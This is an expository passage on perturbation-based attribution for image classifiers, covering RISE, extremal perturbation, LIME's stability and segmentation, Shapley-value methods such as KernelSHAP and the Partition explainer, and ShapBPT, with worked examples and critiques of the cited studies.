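Here $I$ is the image, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $N$ is the number of masks. To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues set each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to one or zero with equal probability, enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

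RISE uses a coarse grid for two reasons. Masking each pixel independently can affect the classifier in unnatural ways, since slight changes in pixel values can change its confidence sharply. It also allows $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, so a good estimate would need far more samples. Because the masks are randomly shifted, a RISE map has no visible cell borders and a different value at each pixel. But pixels a few positions apart are nearly always visible or hidden together, so their values hardly differ. The effective unit is still a patch with blurred edges, about 32 pixels wide.

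A pixel that has no influence gets the average score over all masks, not zero. In the example of the dog's eyes, where each eye is hidden half the time, each eye gets 0.9 and an irrelevant piece of background gets 0.7. So only the differences between pixels within a RISE map are informative. With too few masks, these differences also contain sampling noise, and Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps in which the background stays speckled.

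Their maps could still explain particular mistakes. When a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. In their tests on ImageNet, RISE beat occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion. But on ResNet-50 it used 8,000 forward passes per picture, while LIME used 1,000.

### Extremal perturbation: searching for the best mask

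Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced random sampling with a search. Their method fixes the fraction $a$ of the picture that stays visible, blurs the rest, and looks for the mask that gives the highest class score:

$$m_a=\underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\;\Phi(m\otimes x).$$

$\Phi$ is the class score, $m\otimes x$ is the picture blurred wherever the mask is zero, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The masks must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses, as adversarial images do, instead of the evidence the network normally uses.

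An earlier method by two of the same researchers added up the class score, a penalty for large masks and a penalty for rough ones, so the result depended on how the user balanced the three. The new method removes that choice by fixing the mask's area. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask's values from smallest to largest and penalises any departure from a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that the area requires.

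Fong and colleagues usually repeated the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 per image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the method, unlike LIME and RISE, needs access to the network's gradients.

The extremal area is the smallest one that brings the score back to its original level. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the area gave a higher score than the whole picture, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Areas that small are easy to take in at a glance. In principle, no smaller mask would do as well, but a gradient search can miss the best mask, and this search tried only six areas.

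The unit here is a whole region of a chosen size. A single mask doesn't rank the parts inside it, although comparing masks of increasing area gives a rough order. A mask can also leave out evidence that the classifier would have accepted. If either of two dogs is enough for the label, the smallest mask may keep one and blur the other, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the blurred dog didn't matter.

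### What LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle towards fixed values as the number of masked pictures grows. For a very wide kernel, which weights all masked pictures equally, the limit for superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

This is twice the difference between the average score when the superpixel is visible and the overall average score. RISE computes the first average, so if both methods used the same masks, a wide-kernel LIME and RISE would rank the superpixels identically. This fits Pihlgren and Främling's finding that the attribution formula matters little when there are enough samples. With several thousand random masks, LIME's formula scored 25.8% and RISE's scored 25.6%.

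In the example with the eyes, the formula gives each eye a coefficient of $2(0.9-0.7)=0.4$, so LIME finds the redundant evidence that small-patch occlusion misses. If the classifier instead gives 0.9 only when both eyes are visible, the average score is 0.5 when a given eye is visible and 0.3 overall, so each coefficient is again 0.4. Occlusion, which gave each eye zero before, now gives each 0.8. Comparing a LIME map with an occlusion map can therefore show whether the classifier needs both eyes or just one, which the LIME map alone can't show.

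Splitting evidence between superpixels also reduces its weight. Garreau and Mardaoui studied an artificial classifier that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it spans $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. Four superpixels get about 0.125 each, or 0.5 in total. The first superpixel's coefficient halves even when only a few of the shape's pixels fall in a second one, so a small shift in a boundary can noticeably change the map.

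For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $\xi_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds the results, the limit is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel and $\bar\xi_u$ is the replacement value. This connects LIME with integrated gradients, a method that scores single pixels. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at each pixel along a straight path between the replacement picture and the original, then multiplies it by the difference between the two pixel values. If the classifier is close to linear along that path, adding up these pixel values within each superpixel should approximate LIME.

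Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on 1,000 pictures by comparing the five highest superpixels from each method. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared superpixels divided by the number of distinct superpixels in the two lists. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on tiny pictures. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, or about three shared superpixels out of five, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The link is therefore well above chance for modern networks, but loose. It also means that LIME can be viewed as a coarse version of a pixel-level map, with positive and negative pixels cancelling inside each superpixel.

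### Why two runs of LIME differ

LIME draws its masks at random, so a second run fits the linear model to different data and gives different coefficients. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the coefficients still depend on which seed was chosen.

More superpixels make the problem worse when the number of masked pictures stays the same. The linear model can't match a classifier exactly, and the leftover error acts as noise. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the uncertainty of each coefficient after $n$ masks is roughly

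$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n-d}}.$$

With 1,000 masks, going from 50 to 200 superpixels raises the noise in each coefficient by only about 9%. But if evidence that once filled one superpixel now spreads evenly over four, each coefficient falls to a quarter of its former size. The coefficients become hard to tell apart from noise, and their ranking changes between runs. Restoring the original ratio of coefficient size to noise takes about 16 times as many masks.

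The uncertainty rises sharply as $d$ approaches $n$. With 49 segments and 50 masked pictures, LIME has to estimate 50 numbers, including the constant, from 50 observations. In that setting, LIME's formula scored 6.8% in tests by Pihlgren and Främling, while RISE's simple average scored 16.0% with the same number of random masks. With 400 masks, LIME's formula was slightly ahead, at 24.1% against 22.9%.

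Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients are stable once the number of masks $n$ exceeds a bound that grows as $d^7$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels. Doubling $d$ therefore multiplies the bound by 128. The bound is too large to be of much practical use because it also contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6\times10^{27}$ at the default kernel width. In their experiments on simple classifiers, 1,000 masks were enough for the coefficients to closely match the predicted values.

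In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) give more realistic evidence from scanned documents. They repeated LIME on the same pages with new random masks and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. They treated each block of text as one unit and divided the background with a grid. Agreement fell from 0.875 with the background as a single unit to 0.843 with a 4 by 4 grid, 0.763 with a 10 by 10 grid and 0.615 with a 30 by 10 grid.

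LIME can be fairly stable on ordinary photographs. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran it ten times with the default settings on each of 100 ImageNet pictures and found an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they compared only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, leaving out the weak ones, whose order is most likely to change.

Several variants of LIME are meant to reduce the variation by changing how masked pictures are sampled. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes S-LIME, which estimates how many masked pictures are needed for a stable explanation, and DSEG-LIME, which samples from a hierarchy of larger and smaller segments.

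### How the segmentation changes the answer

Even with unlimited samples, LIME can only highlight the regions that the segmentation produces. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested this on microscope pictures of blood cells. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria, chose 100 pictures of infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. They then compared LIME's highest-ranked superpixel with the marked area in the 85 pictures that the network classified correctly.

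Quick-Shift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, agreed least with the human reference, with an average Jaccard index of 0.52. Felzenszwalb's algorithm reached 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98. Compact-Watershed grows regions outward from seed points and keeps them small and even.

The comparison put Quick-Shift at a disadvantage because Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other algorithms to maximise this score. When they tuned Quick-Shift as well, its score rose to 0.89, so most of its deficit came from its settings. An overlap of 0.98 between one superpixel and a hand-marked area is surprisingly high, and would be easier to explain if the calculation had also counted background pixels outside both. The study measured plausibility and doesn't establish that the network relied on the marked areas. Schallner and colleagues also expected Compact-Watershed to do worse on large,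 uneven features. They planned a second test on tobacco plants but abandoned it when the classifier reached only 50% accuracy.

Documents are a harder case for superpixels, which group pixels of similar colour, because a document's meaning comes from its text and layout. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. Better explanations score higher in the insertion test and lower in the deletion test.

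| Units | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background unit | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to units that follow the structure of the page, but the stability figures fit a simpler explanation based on the number of units. A 4 by 4 grid was the most stable option even though it cuts through the text, probably because it has only 16 units.

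Text boxes get better insertion and deletion scores, but the comparison may not be fair. When only the text boxes are units, the background is never blacked out, and much of their advantage may come from that. Adding a single unit for the background cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179.

Many documents in the collection carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier studies found that classifiers use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. LIME with SLIC ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, so anyone who looked only at the top regions would have missed it. The likely reason is that SLIC merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

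This test uses only pages where maps made with text boxes had already highlighted the code, so it can't reveal cases where SLIC did better. It still shows that a segmentation can hide a shortcut. Text boxes helped because one of them matched the code. Smaller units would not necessarily have helped, since cutting the code into several pieces would have divided its weight among them.

### What replaces the hidden part

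An attribution from masking measures the difference between the original content and its replacement. The formula for linear classifiers makes this exact. Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of the pixels in one superpixel. If LIME replaces them with black, the superpixel's coefficient equals their total brightness. If LIME replaces them with their mean colour, the total doesn't change and the coefficient is zero, even though the classifier depends only on that superpixel. Replacing pixels with black fails in a different case, because it doesn't change a region that is already black. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments with handwritten digits, LIME gave a black corner a coefficient of zero, although the classifier gave its largest weights to that corner.

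Every common replacement has a weakness of this kind. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blur works poorly with small units. Flat colours remove more information but add sharp edges. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixel values instead of grey.

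Lindl and colleagues tested eight fixed replacements for hidden superpixels in LIME, including black, the superpixel's mean colour and the mean colour of its neighbours. On one picture of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of the eight. They suggest that such failures may occur because the replacement colour is too close to the original or because the outline of the hidden superpixel reveals what was there.

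LIME ranked the band-aid first when an inpainting model filled the hidden parts of the image with realistic content. This is a success only if the classifier did rely on the band-aid. The gradient at the pixels gave some evidence that it did, but the example is a single picture chosen to make the point.

Inpainting can also put back what it was meant to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels left thin traces of the fruit around their edges, which the inpainting model used to redraw it. Widening the hole by 8 pixels removed the fruit, and the classifier's confidence fell substantially. The wider hole also covers part of the neighbouring superpixels, so the units overlap and the map becomes a little less precise.

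Inpainting the hidden superpixels improved modestly on ordinary LIME across 100 pictures. Lindl and colleagues scored each map by cropping the picture to the highlighted region, giving lower (better) scores to small crops that the classifier still recognised. The average was −1.82 for inpainting with holes widened by 3 pixels and −1.63 for ordinary LIME, but scores for the middle half of the pictures spanned more than a point with either method. The 3-pixel width was also chosen as the best of four on the same pictures. Runs agreed slightly less with inpainting than with ordinary LIME (0.852 against 0.889), perhaps because the content painted into a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are hidden.

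The quality of the inpainting matters too. Lindl and colleagues measured how much masked pictures differed from real ones in the features that a classifier extracts. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, the inpainting model they chose, and 30.5 for filling with mean colours. It was 56.5 for DeepFill, an older inpainting model, so by this measure its pictures were less realistic than those filled with mean colours.

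## Dividing the score with Shapley values

Shapley-value methods take the difference between the score of the full image and the score of the fully masked image, and divide exactly that amount among the units. The values in a LIME or RISE map need not add up to any particular total.

### The Shapley value and its properties

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to share what they earn together. For a classifier, the players are the units of the image, and $v(S)$ is the class score when only the units in the set $S$ are visible. Imagine starting from the fully masked picture and revealing the units one at a time. Each unit changes the score by some amount when it appears, and that amount can depend on what is already visible. A unit's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. For unit $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ units,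 it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the units in $S$, and no others, appear before unit $i$.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) lists four properties of this division. In terms of images, they are:

- Efficiency: the values of all the units add up to the full score minus the fully masked score.
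- Dummy: a unit that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two units that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

No other division has all four properties. Efficiency matters most for reading a map. In any single order, the changes lead step by step from the masked score to the full one, so they add up to the difference between the two scores. Averaging over orders keeps that sum the same. If a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a plain grey rectangle, the map divides up 0.8, and a region with a value of 0.4 accounts for half of the rise.

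### Why exact values are out of reach

The formula needs the score for every subset of units. Each of 50 regions can be visible or hidden, so there are $2^{50}$ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At 1,000 forward passes per second, running them all would take about 36,000 years. With 20 regions, it would take 17 minutes. For the 50,176 pixels of an ordinary input image, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

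A better algorithm is unlikely to help in general. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapBPT* that exact computation is at least #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast solution. Programs therefore estimate the values, most simply by drawing random orders and averaging the changes. Each order of 50 regions takes 49 forward passes, plus two that all the orders share. One order of single pixels would take 50,175 passes, plus the same two.

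### Changing the units changes the answer

Suppose a picture has three regions. Regions $a$ and $b$ are two halves of an object, and $c$ is the background. The score is 0.9 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise.

The regions can be revealed in six orders. In each order, the score stays at 0 until the last region appears, and that region gets the whole 0.9. Each region comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets $0.9\times 2/6=0.3$. The two halves of the object together get 0.6.

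If we merge $a$ and $b$ into one unit, there are only two orders, object first or background first. Each unit comes last once, so the object and the background each get 0.45.

Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for grouped units, give $a$ and $b$ separate scores but use only the orders in which they are adjacent. These orders are $abc$, $bac$, $cab$ and $cba$. The background comes last in two of them and gets 0.45. Each half of the object comes last in one and gets 0.225.

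| Units | $a$ | $b$ | Whole object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate regions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $a$ and $b$ merged | – | – | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $a$ and $b$ as a group (Owen) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The classifier and the picture are the same in every row, but the object seems twice as important as the background when the three regions are separate, and only equally important when its halves are merged. This is because the two orders that Owen values leave out, $acb$ and $bca$, both end with half of the object.

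The effect can be much larger. Cutting the object into nine pieces and leaving the background whole gives the object 0.81 of the 0.9, while cutting the background into nine pieces and leaving the object whole gives the object 0.09. Using finer units in a Shapley map therefore changes how much credit each region gets, as well as the map's resolution.

This classifier is an extreme case because no region raises the score without the others. If the score were a sum of contributions from each region, merging regions would not change the object's total. The total changes when the score depends on several of the object's pieces together with something outside it, as when the network recognises a boat only on water.

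### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which is short for "Shapley additive explanations" and is also the name of their software library. They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the masked pictures have the right weights. KernelSHAP hides random combinations of units, runs the classifier and fits a linear model, just as LIME does. But it drops LIME's penalty for complexity, and it gives a picture with $s$ of its $M$ units visible the weight

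$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

LIME's weight falls steadily as more of the picture is hidden. KernelSHAP's weight is highest when almost everything is visible or almost everything is hidden, and lowest in the middle, because pictures with only one unit visible or one unit hidden show what that unit adds on its own or when added last. For the full picture and the fully masked one, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The linear model must therefore match both scores exactly, which guarantees that the values add up to the difference between them.

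The difference from LIME is large in practice. With 50 regions, more than half of KernelSHAP's total weight falls on pictures with at most five regions visible or at most five hidden. LIME's standard software hides each region with probability one half, so it would produce such a picture about four times in a billion samples.

In the three-region example, LIME with a very wide kernel gives each region 0.225, for a total of 0.675. LIME's linear model predicts a score of 0.45 for the full picture, half the true value. KernelSHAP gives each region 0.3 and correctly predicts 0 when all regions are hidden and 0.9 when all are visible. However, it also predicts 0.6 for a picture with two visible regions, which actually scores 0.

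KernelSHAP needs large units for the same reason LIME does, and the documentation of the explanation library DIANNA advises users to segment the image first. Lundberg and Lee used single pixels on handwritten digits, but those images are tiny, and each map still took 50,000 samples.

A KernelSHAP map of a photograph usually consists of flat patches, one per superpixel. Red patches raise the score of the chosen class and blue patches lower it. Readers used to Grad-CAM can easily misread the blue patches, because Grad-CAM maps usually use blue for areas with little or no attribution. In a SHAP map, those areas are nearly white.

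The Shapley values also depend on whether $v$ is a raw score or a probability. Class probabilities add up to 1, so a region can be blue for "heron" just because it makes "egret" more likely.

### Pixel-level maps from gradients

One backward pass returns the gradient at every pixel, so gradient-based SHAP methods can score all 50,176 pixels without masking them separately. The library's GradientExplainer uses a method called expected gradients. It draws a picture $x'$ at random from a background set of other images and picks a random point on the straight line between $x'$ and the picture $x$. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two pictures. innsight's *Expected Gradients* gives the average over many draws as

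$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x-x')\odot\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. By default, SHAP uses 200 samples. With enough of them, the values add up to the picture's score minus the average score of the background images. The reference is therefore a collection of ordinary pictures, and a different collection gives a different map.

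These values only approximate Shapley values. The Shapley formula turns each pixel fully on or off, while expected gradients change all the pixels gradually and together. For example, a score might be $0.9\,p^2q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the brightnesses of two pixels, both 1 in the picture and 0 in the reference. The score is 0 unless both pixels are on, so each has a Shapley value of 0.45. Expected gradients give 0.6 to $p$ and 0.3 to $q$, because the score is more sensitive to $p$ as the two pixels brighten together. Both pairs of values add up to 0.9.

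Captum's *GradientShap*, a variant that also adds random noise to the picture, approximates SHAP values by assuming that the input features are independent and the explanation is linear. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent. Lundberg and Lee proposed another fast method, Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of the network and chains them backward through the layers. It also relies on a linear approximation.

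The maps are typically speckled with red and blue dots, as noisy as other maps of pixel gradients, and a single red dot means very little. Adding up the dots over a region removes much of the noise, but the sum still differs from the value the region would have had as one unit, for the same reason that the object was worth 0.6 in pieces and 0.45 whole.

Users of the SHAP library can get a smoother map by adding noise to the input or by explaining the class score from an intermediate layer. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* takes the second approach at the seventh layer, where the grid is 56 by 56 cells, and notes that this is easier than explaining the input pixels because the layer is closer to the output.

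A blank area can also have a strong colour. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* discusses handwritten digits in which the empty middle of a zero counts as evidence for "zero", and the gap at the top of a four counts as evidence against "nine". These areas matter because SHAP compares the digit with background images, and many other digits have ink in those places.

### The Partition explainer

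For photographs, the SHAP library also has the Partition explainer, which scores rectangles and chooses their sizes as it goes. It cuts the image in half along its longest side, then cuts the halves in half, and can continue down to single pixels. The cuts form a tree, and the program computes Owen values over it. (A contributor on GitHub has pointed out that, for a tree with several levels, the correct name is the Winter value.)

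Rashid and colleagues write out the rule. Let $Q$ be the part of the picture that is already visible, and suppose pixel $i$ lies in $T_1$, one of the two halves of rectangle $T$. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

In other words, the program averages the change in score when the other half is already visible with the change when it is still hidden. When it reaches a rectangle that it won't divide further, it reveals the whole rectangle, measures the change in score and spreads that change evenly over the rectangle's pixels. For the three-region example, this rule gives the same 0.225, 0.225 and 0.45 as before.

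Each extra level of halving multiplies the number of forward passes by about four. According to SHAP's documentation, the total is only quadratic in the number of pixels, but a 224 by 224 image would still need around 2.5 billion passes. The program therefore limits the number of passes, and SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 per image. If the cuts were uniform, 256 passes would be enough for roughly 16 rectangles of 56 by 56 pixels, which is coarser than Grad-CAM's grid of 49 cells.

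The program uses its budget to split the rectangles with the largest values, so a single map can have small blocks in one place and very large ones elsewhere. A large pale block may be unimportant, or it may contain strong positive and negative evidence that cancels out. If one half is worth 0.2 and the other −0.2, the rectangle's total is zero, and the program may never split it.

The colours can also mislead because they show value per pixel. Suppose a block of 112 by 112 pixels has a total value of 0.30, and one of 14 by 14 pixels has 0.02. Each pixel in the small block has more than four times the value of a pixel in the large block, so the small block looks much stronger, although the large block accounts for fifteen times as much of the score.

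The tree determines the edges of the blocks, so they don't show where the evidence begins or ends. SHAP's *Partition explainer* says that the method often leaves credit on a whole branch of the tree, and considers this suitable for images because it makes sense to credit a connected area. This is less suitable when a rectangle contains part of a bird and part of the sky. ShapBPT and O-Shap address this with regions that follow the content of the picture.

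The library's ResNet-50 example shows how easy it is to read too much into these maps. It compares a run of 100 evaluations, which fills hidden areas by inpainting, with a run of 5,000, which blurs them. The example attributes the finer detail in the second map to the extra evaluations, although the replacement method also changed. It also attributes the label "American egret" to a bump on the bird's neck. The red blocks can show that the neck region raised the egret score, but not that its shape was the reason.

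### The choice of game

The four properties hold for any function $v$ the user supplies. They guarantee that the score is divided fairly within the chosen game, which consists of the units and the rule for hiding them, but they don't establish that it is the right game. In the worked example, 0.6 and 0.45 are both correct values for the object, but they belong to different games.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) made the best-known version of this objection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to the same model give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". One method they criticized was the conditional expectation, which Lundberg and Lee had used to define SHAP values. It sets $v(S)$ to the model's average output over inputs that agree with the original on the features in $S$.

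Filling hidden regions with an inpainting program can give credit to something the model does not use. Suppose a classifier uses only a dog's face, and the program paints a convincing face whenever the body alone is visible. The score is then 0.9 if the face, the body or both are visible, and 0 if neither is, so the face and the body get 0.45 each. If hidden regions are replaced with grey instead, the face gets 0.9 and the body gets nothing. The dummy property holds in both games, because the body does change $v$ in the first one.

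Sundararajan and Najmi also found that, for a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, the conditional version gave non-zero values to the other seven.

The conditional version is even harder to apply literally to images. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of an input is unique in the training data, all its features receive equal values. This happens because the first feature revealed identifies the input and receives all the credit, and each feature is first equally often. Two photographs almost never share an identical superpixel, so a map computed directly from the training images would be one uniform colour.

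Some critics also doubt the properties themselves. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the dummy property is wrong for pixels, because each pixel in a region may be redundant while the region as a whole matters. This argument fails as stated, because a pixel is a dummy only if it never changes the score, whatever else is visible. If every pixel in the region were a dummy, revealing them one by one would never change the score, and the region would contribute nothing. Their complaint about symmetry is better founded. Two pixels in different places hardly ever make the same difference in every context, so the symmetry property is mostly irrelevant to pixels, though this doesn't make it false.

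In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to linearity. A game with 50 regions has $2^{50}$ scores, and the Shapley value reduces them to 50 numbers, so many different games have the same values. For example, the dog's eyes get the same Shapley values, and the same LIME coefficients, whether the classifier needs one eye or both. Li and colleagues conclude that Shapley rankings are not always reliable for finding the units that raise the score most when revealed first, and they propose nonlinear alternatives.

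Defenders of Shapley values have replied in several ways. Sundararajan and Najmi recommended Baseline Shapley to repair the method. It takes every hidden feature's value from one fixed reference input. The properties then apply to the model itself, so a pixel that the classifier never uses gets zero. Replacing hidden units with grey, or with pixels from a blurred copy of the picture, follows this rule. Inpainting does not follow it, because what the program paints depends on what is visible. The user still has to choose the reference, and a black one gives zero to every black pixel.

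*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) sets out axioms for $v$. Only one game satisfies them, Joint Baseline Shapley, which depends on both the model's output and the probability of each masked input. This would reduce the influence of masked pictures that look like nothing in the training data. But it requires estimating the probability of any given image, which is very hard for photographs, and the values no longer add up to a plain difference in score.

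Lundberg and Lee offered evidence that Shapley values match how people assign credit. They told 52 people a story about three men who jointly earned $1 for each correct answer given by the highest scorer. The men got 5, 4 and 0 answers right, so they earned $5, which Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and $0. The participants' divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This supports the division rule, but the story specifies the players, whereas someone has to choose them for an image.

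Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the most modest defence in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They accept that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in Shapley methods. In their view, axioms are useful because they turn a dispute about which map is correct into an explicit modelling decision, which researchers should report along with the heatmap. This standard is reasonable, but they organise their survey around five choices and don't include the units as a separate choice. For images they should, because changing only the units can move an object's share of the score from 0.09 to 0.81.

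## Choosing the size of the regions

SHAP's Partition explainer splits the rectangles with the largest values first, so it uses more of its forward passes on those parts of the image. But it places its cuts without regard to what is in the picture, so isolating an off-centre bird can take many cuts, and each extra level of cuts requires many more passes. Several newer methods also try to use small regions only where the evidence is, which leaves fewer regions to read and takes fewer passes. They differ in how they create the regions and how they choose which ones to divide.

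### Building regions from colour

ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree, which engineers originally developed for image encoding. It first builds the tree from the pixels up, then works down from the whole image:

1. Treat every pixel as a region.
2. Find the two neighbouring regions with the smallest "distance" and merge them.
3. Repeat until the whole image is one region. A 224 by 224 image takes 50,175 merges, none of which involves the classifier.
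4. Undo the last merge, which gives two regions, and compute their Owen values.
5. Split the region with the largest total attribution into the two parts it came from. Continue until the budget of forward passes runs out.
6. Spread each remaining region's value evenly over its pixels.

The distance between regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ depends on the region they would form together:

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\text{clr}^2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}.$$

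The program computes $\text{clr}^2$ by squaring the range of values in each colour channel and adding the three squares. Suppose two patches of sky together span 10 brightness levels in each channel, while a patch of sky and a patch of bird span 100. If both pairs have the same sizes and outlines, the distance between sky and bird is 100 times the distance between the two sky patches, so the sky patches merge first. The area term delays the merging of large regions, which keeps the tree balanced.

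Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images with a budget of 100 passes. Leaving out colour lowered the best overlap with the human outline of the object by 24.4%, while leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 3.8%.

The budget limits how small the regions can get. To split a region, the program has to test its two parts with different combinations of the other regions visible, and the number of combinations doubles at each level. Splitting the whole image evenly therefore takes 2 passes for the first level, 8 for the second, 32 for the third, and so on. Following a single region down takes 2, then 4, then 8. If every cut halves the area of a 224 by 224 image, the budgets that Rashid and colleagues used allow the following:

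| Budget | Even splitting | Smallest region if all splits follow one spot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 regions of 6,272 pixels | 1,568 pixels |
| 500 | 16 regions of 3,136 pixels | 392 pixels |
| 1,000 | 32 regions of 1,568 pixels | 196 pixels |

With 1,000 passes, ShapBPT can produce regions as small as about the area of a 14 by 14 square, but only in one part of the image. If the evidence covers much of the image, the regions stay large.

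The pseudocode in the paper's appendix doesn't match step 5. It ranks regions by a weight that halves with every split, so it would divide the whole image level by level, regardless of the attributions. The regions would still follow colour but would not be finer where the evidence is.

### How ShapBPT compares with rectangles

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with up to 11 other method settings on seven tasks. They ran ShapBPT, the Partition explainer and LIME with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000. Their four scores were insertion, deletion, overlap with human outlines at the best threshold, and overlap with those outlines over all thresholds.

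| Task | Images | Reported result for ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 574 | At or near the top on all four scores |
| Artificial model that uses exactly the outlined object | 574 | Better than rectangles at every budget |
| Swin vision transformer, photographs | 621 | Best on all four scores |
| YOLO11 object detector | 274 | Better than rectangles on most scores |
| Hair colour and glasses in faces | 400 | High scores, especially for overlap |
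| Defects in hazelnuts | 280 | Clearly better than rectangles and LIME |
| ViT-Base vision transformer, photographs | 593 | Clearly better than rectangles |

On ResNet-50, the Partition explainer, which uses rectangles, did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion but worse on deletion. Grad-CAM was the only method with overlap scores similar to ShapBPT's, although Rashid and colleagues considered its maps blurrier. Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT did better than most other methods even with only 100 passes.

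LIME's segmentation settings put it at an unnecessary disadvantage. It used Quick-Shift superpixels, which agreed least with the hand-marked areas in the malaria study. The number of segments also rose with the sample budget, reaching 200 at 1,000 samples, so some of the extra samples went into estimating more coefficients.

The significance tests in the appendix add little. For each task and score, an analysis of variance rejected the hypothesis that all the methods had the same average (p ≤ 0.009 in every case). A single unusually bad method could produce this result, so it doesn't show that ShapBPT outperformed any particular method. The test also assumes independent samples, but all the methods explained the same images.

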